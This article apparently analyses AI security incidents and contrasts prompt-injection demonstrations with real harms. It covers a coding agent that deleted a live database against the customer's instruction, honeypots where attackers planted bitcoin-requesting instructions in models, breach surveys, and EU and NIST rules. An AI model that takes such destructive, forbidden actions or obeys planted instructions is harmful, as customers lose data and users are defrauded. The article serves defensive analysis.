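Prompt injection accounts for 85% of the demonstrations and 3% of the incidents with real harm. In the 62 real cases without an attacker, agents mostly did what their task required but missed an ordinary hazard. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database although the customer had told it not to change anything.

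Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt that incident offline. An agent had to fix a bug in a program whose tests used the same database as the live site, so running the tests wiped the real records. Current models did this in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database, the records survived in all 15 sessions, which is good evidence that sharing the database caused the loss. A security team could have prevented the loss by keeping the live database's password away from the agent, even though no attacker was involved.

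Across 108 such reconstructions, injected instructions led to harm in 0 to 28% of runs, depending on the model, while malicious or altered tools and software packages led to harm in 49 to 73%. Cybersecurity already deals with tampered packages, and one familiar defence is to approve a specific version and reject any file that differs from it.

The catalogue can't show how many incidents began with a stolen password or an exposed server, because it leaves out those caused by a company's infrastructure. AI models also did most of the labelling. In 66 of the 72 real cases, a second check agreed with the label on whether an attacker was present. Six disagreements are a lot when only ten cases had an attacker.

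### Stolen passwords, exposed servers and flawed code

An IBM-sponsored survey by the Ponemon Institute comes closer to measuring these. It covered 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. According to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), more than 20% of them reported a breach aimed at AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. If those percentages are of the organisations with an AI breach, each represents roughly 33 organisations.

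The survey a year earlier, IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025), put the share of organisations reporting an AI breach at 13%, and 97% of those said they lacked proper access controls for AI. The 97% figure means little unless we know how many organisations without an AI breach also lacked such controls.

IBM, which sells security services, uses categories that don't settle the question either, because an attacker might compromise a plug-in through a coding flaw or a prompt injection.

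In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) of the Technical University of Denmark set up decoy servers that imitated Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computers. Ollama requires no login by default, and a search engine for internet devices listed nearly 20,000 publicly reachable Ollama servers. Four decoys recorded 290,887 interactions over 84 days in the summer of 2026.

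About 79% of these requests only asked what models or software the server had, and some probably came from legitimate research scanners. The rest included clear conventional attacks, such as attempts to read files containing cloud passwords and to install cryptocurrency miners. A few visitors targeted the model itself, using 27 requests to try to plant instructions that would make it ask its users for bitcoin. This kind of attack gets in through an unsecured server and does harm through the model's behaviour, so a team that understood only server security or only model behaviour would miss part of it.

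The decoys can't measure the use of stolen passwords, because they didn't require a password. They also had no real model behind them, which limited how far attacks on learned behaviour could get.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of passwords and keys leaked on GitHub, which found that leaks of credentials for AI services rose 81% in 2025. The survey also found 24,008 secrets in files that connect agents to their tools, 2,117 of which still worked. It doesn't show how many people exploited the leaked credentials.

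General figures on data breaches don't single out AI systems. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, ahead of stolen credentials for the first time. Credentials accounted for 13%, according to eSecurity Planet's summary.

No public source counts all of these together. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that most documented attacks on AI products gain access by conventional methods, and that attacks on a model's learned behaviour are common in research but rare in reports of real harm.

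### How reporting distorts the numbers

Victims notice some kinds of harm more easily than others. In the catalogue by Wang, Alam and colleagues, the most common real harm was lost data (32 of 72 cases). The owner of a deleted database finds out quickly and may complain in public. Researchers' prompt injections most often disclosed data instead (44 of 76), and a company may never learn that its assistant emailed a file to a stranger.

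Differences in reporting rates could change this ratio a lot. Nobody knows the true rates, but suppose, for illustration, that public reports capture 90% of accidents and only 10% of successful prompt injections. The 62 reported incidents without an attacker would then represent about 69 real ones, and the two reported prompt injections would represent 20. The ratio would fall from 31 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1.

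Counting demonstrations exaggerates how much attackers depend on a model's learned behaviour, because researchers can publish a new prompt injection but few would write a paper about finding a password in a public file.

Definitions add to the problem. The OECD, whose definition of an AI system influenced EU law, counts an event as an AI incident only if it caused harm. This excludes failed attacks, although security teams learn a lot from them.

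Pustozerova and colleagues found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve agents. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but doesn't say the logs must record an agent's use of tools or changes to its memory. An attacker who gradually plants false information might do so more than six months before anyone notices. More logging would help investigators, though logs can leak private data and attackers may target the reporting system.

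### Where institutions draw the line

Most institutions give AI attacks their own vocabulary but manage them within cybersecurity. NIST, for example, has a catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues of attacks on machine learning itself, but its draft cybersecurity profile for AI, from December 2025, applies its general Cybersecurity Framework. A company goes through the same six functions as for any other system: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

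MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI, also consists mostly of general cyberattack tactics. Of the 16 tactics that Elzer and colleagues list, only two are specific to AI: getting access to a model and adapting an attack to an AI system. The other 14, which include reconnaissance, stealing credentials and removing data, could describe an ordinary break-in.

In 2025 the European standards body ETSI published baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems, based on a British government code of practice. The requirements cover a system from its design to the end of its life. They address problems such as data poisoning, but ETSI presents the requirements as cybersecurity.

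Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity requirement covers protection against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It also covers weaknesses specific to AI, including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. An adversarial example is therefore a cybersecurity problem under this article, even if nobody has broken into a system. The article treats cybersecurity more broadly than the UN's cybersecurity regulation for vehicles does.

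The article doesn't apply yet. High-risk systems were due to comply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on their type, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved the dates. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. They say the duty to report serious incidents starts on August 2, 2026, before the security requirements.

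### An agenda from Irregular and RAND

Gekker and colleagues take a position between the two sides in their 2026 agenda, led by the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND. They write that AI security is "not simply an extension of traditional cybersecurity", but they want it to build on existing methods and develop new ones only where AI requires them.

Gekker and colleagues disagree with Sinha and colleagues partly because of how they define AI security. They include using AI for cyber defence, measuring how much models help attackers, and containing agents that turn against their operators. Their priorities range from technical standards to a national strategy for deterring foreign governments from stealing AI models. A field that includes deterrence is more than a branch of cybersecurity, but that doesn't help much in deciding who should test a chatbot for prompt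 injection.

They recognise that people use "AI security" in different senses, and rank shared terminology ninth among the most cost-effective priorities. They propose a public glossary that shows where definitions differ, workshops for researchers from different communities, and surveys of how people use the terms. They also warn against standardising too early, because some disputes about words reflect real disagreements that a glossary can't resolve.

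Several of the agenda's authors could profit from it. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, evaluations and audits to AI companies and governments, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. The agenda ranks specifications for top-tier red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness and audit protocols seventh in importance. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents, and the agenda's chapter on agents could expand the market for them.

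The paper discloses all this in detail. RAND also had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations. The rankings came from outside experts, though Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. These companies would earn very little from a free glossary, so the recommendation for one is easier to trust than the recommendation for more red-teaming.
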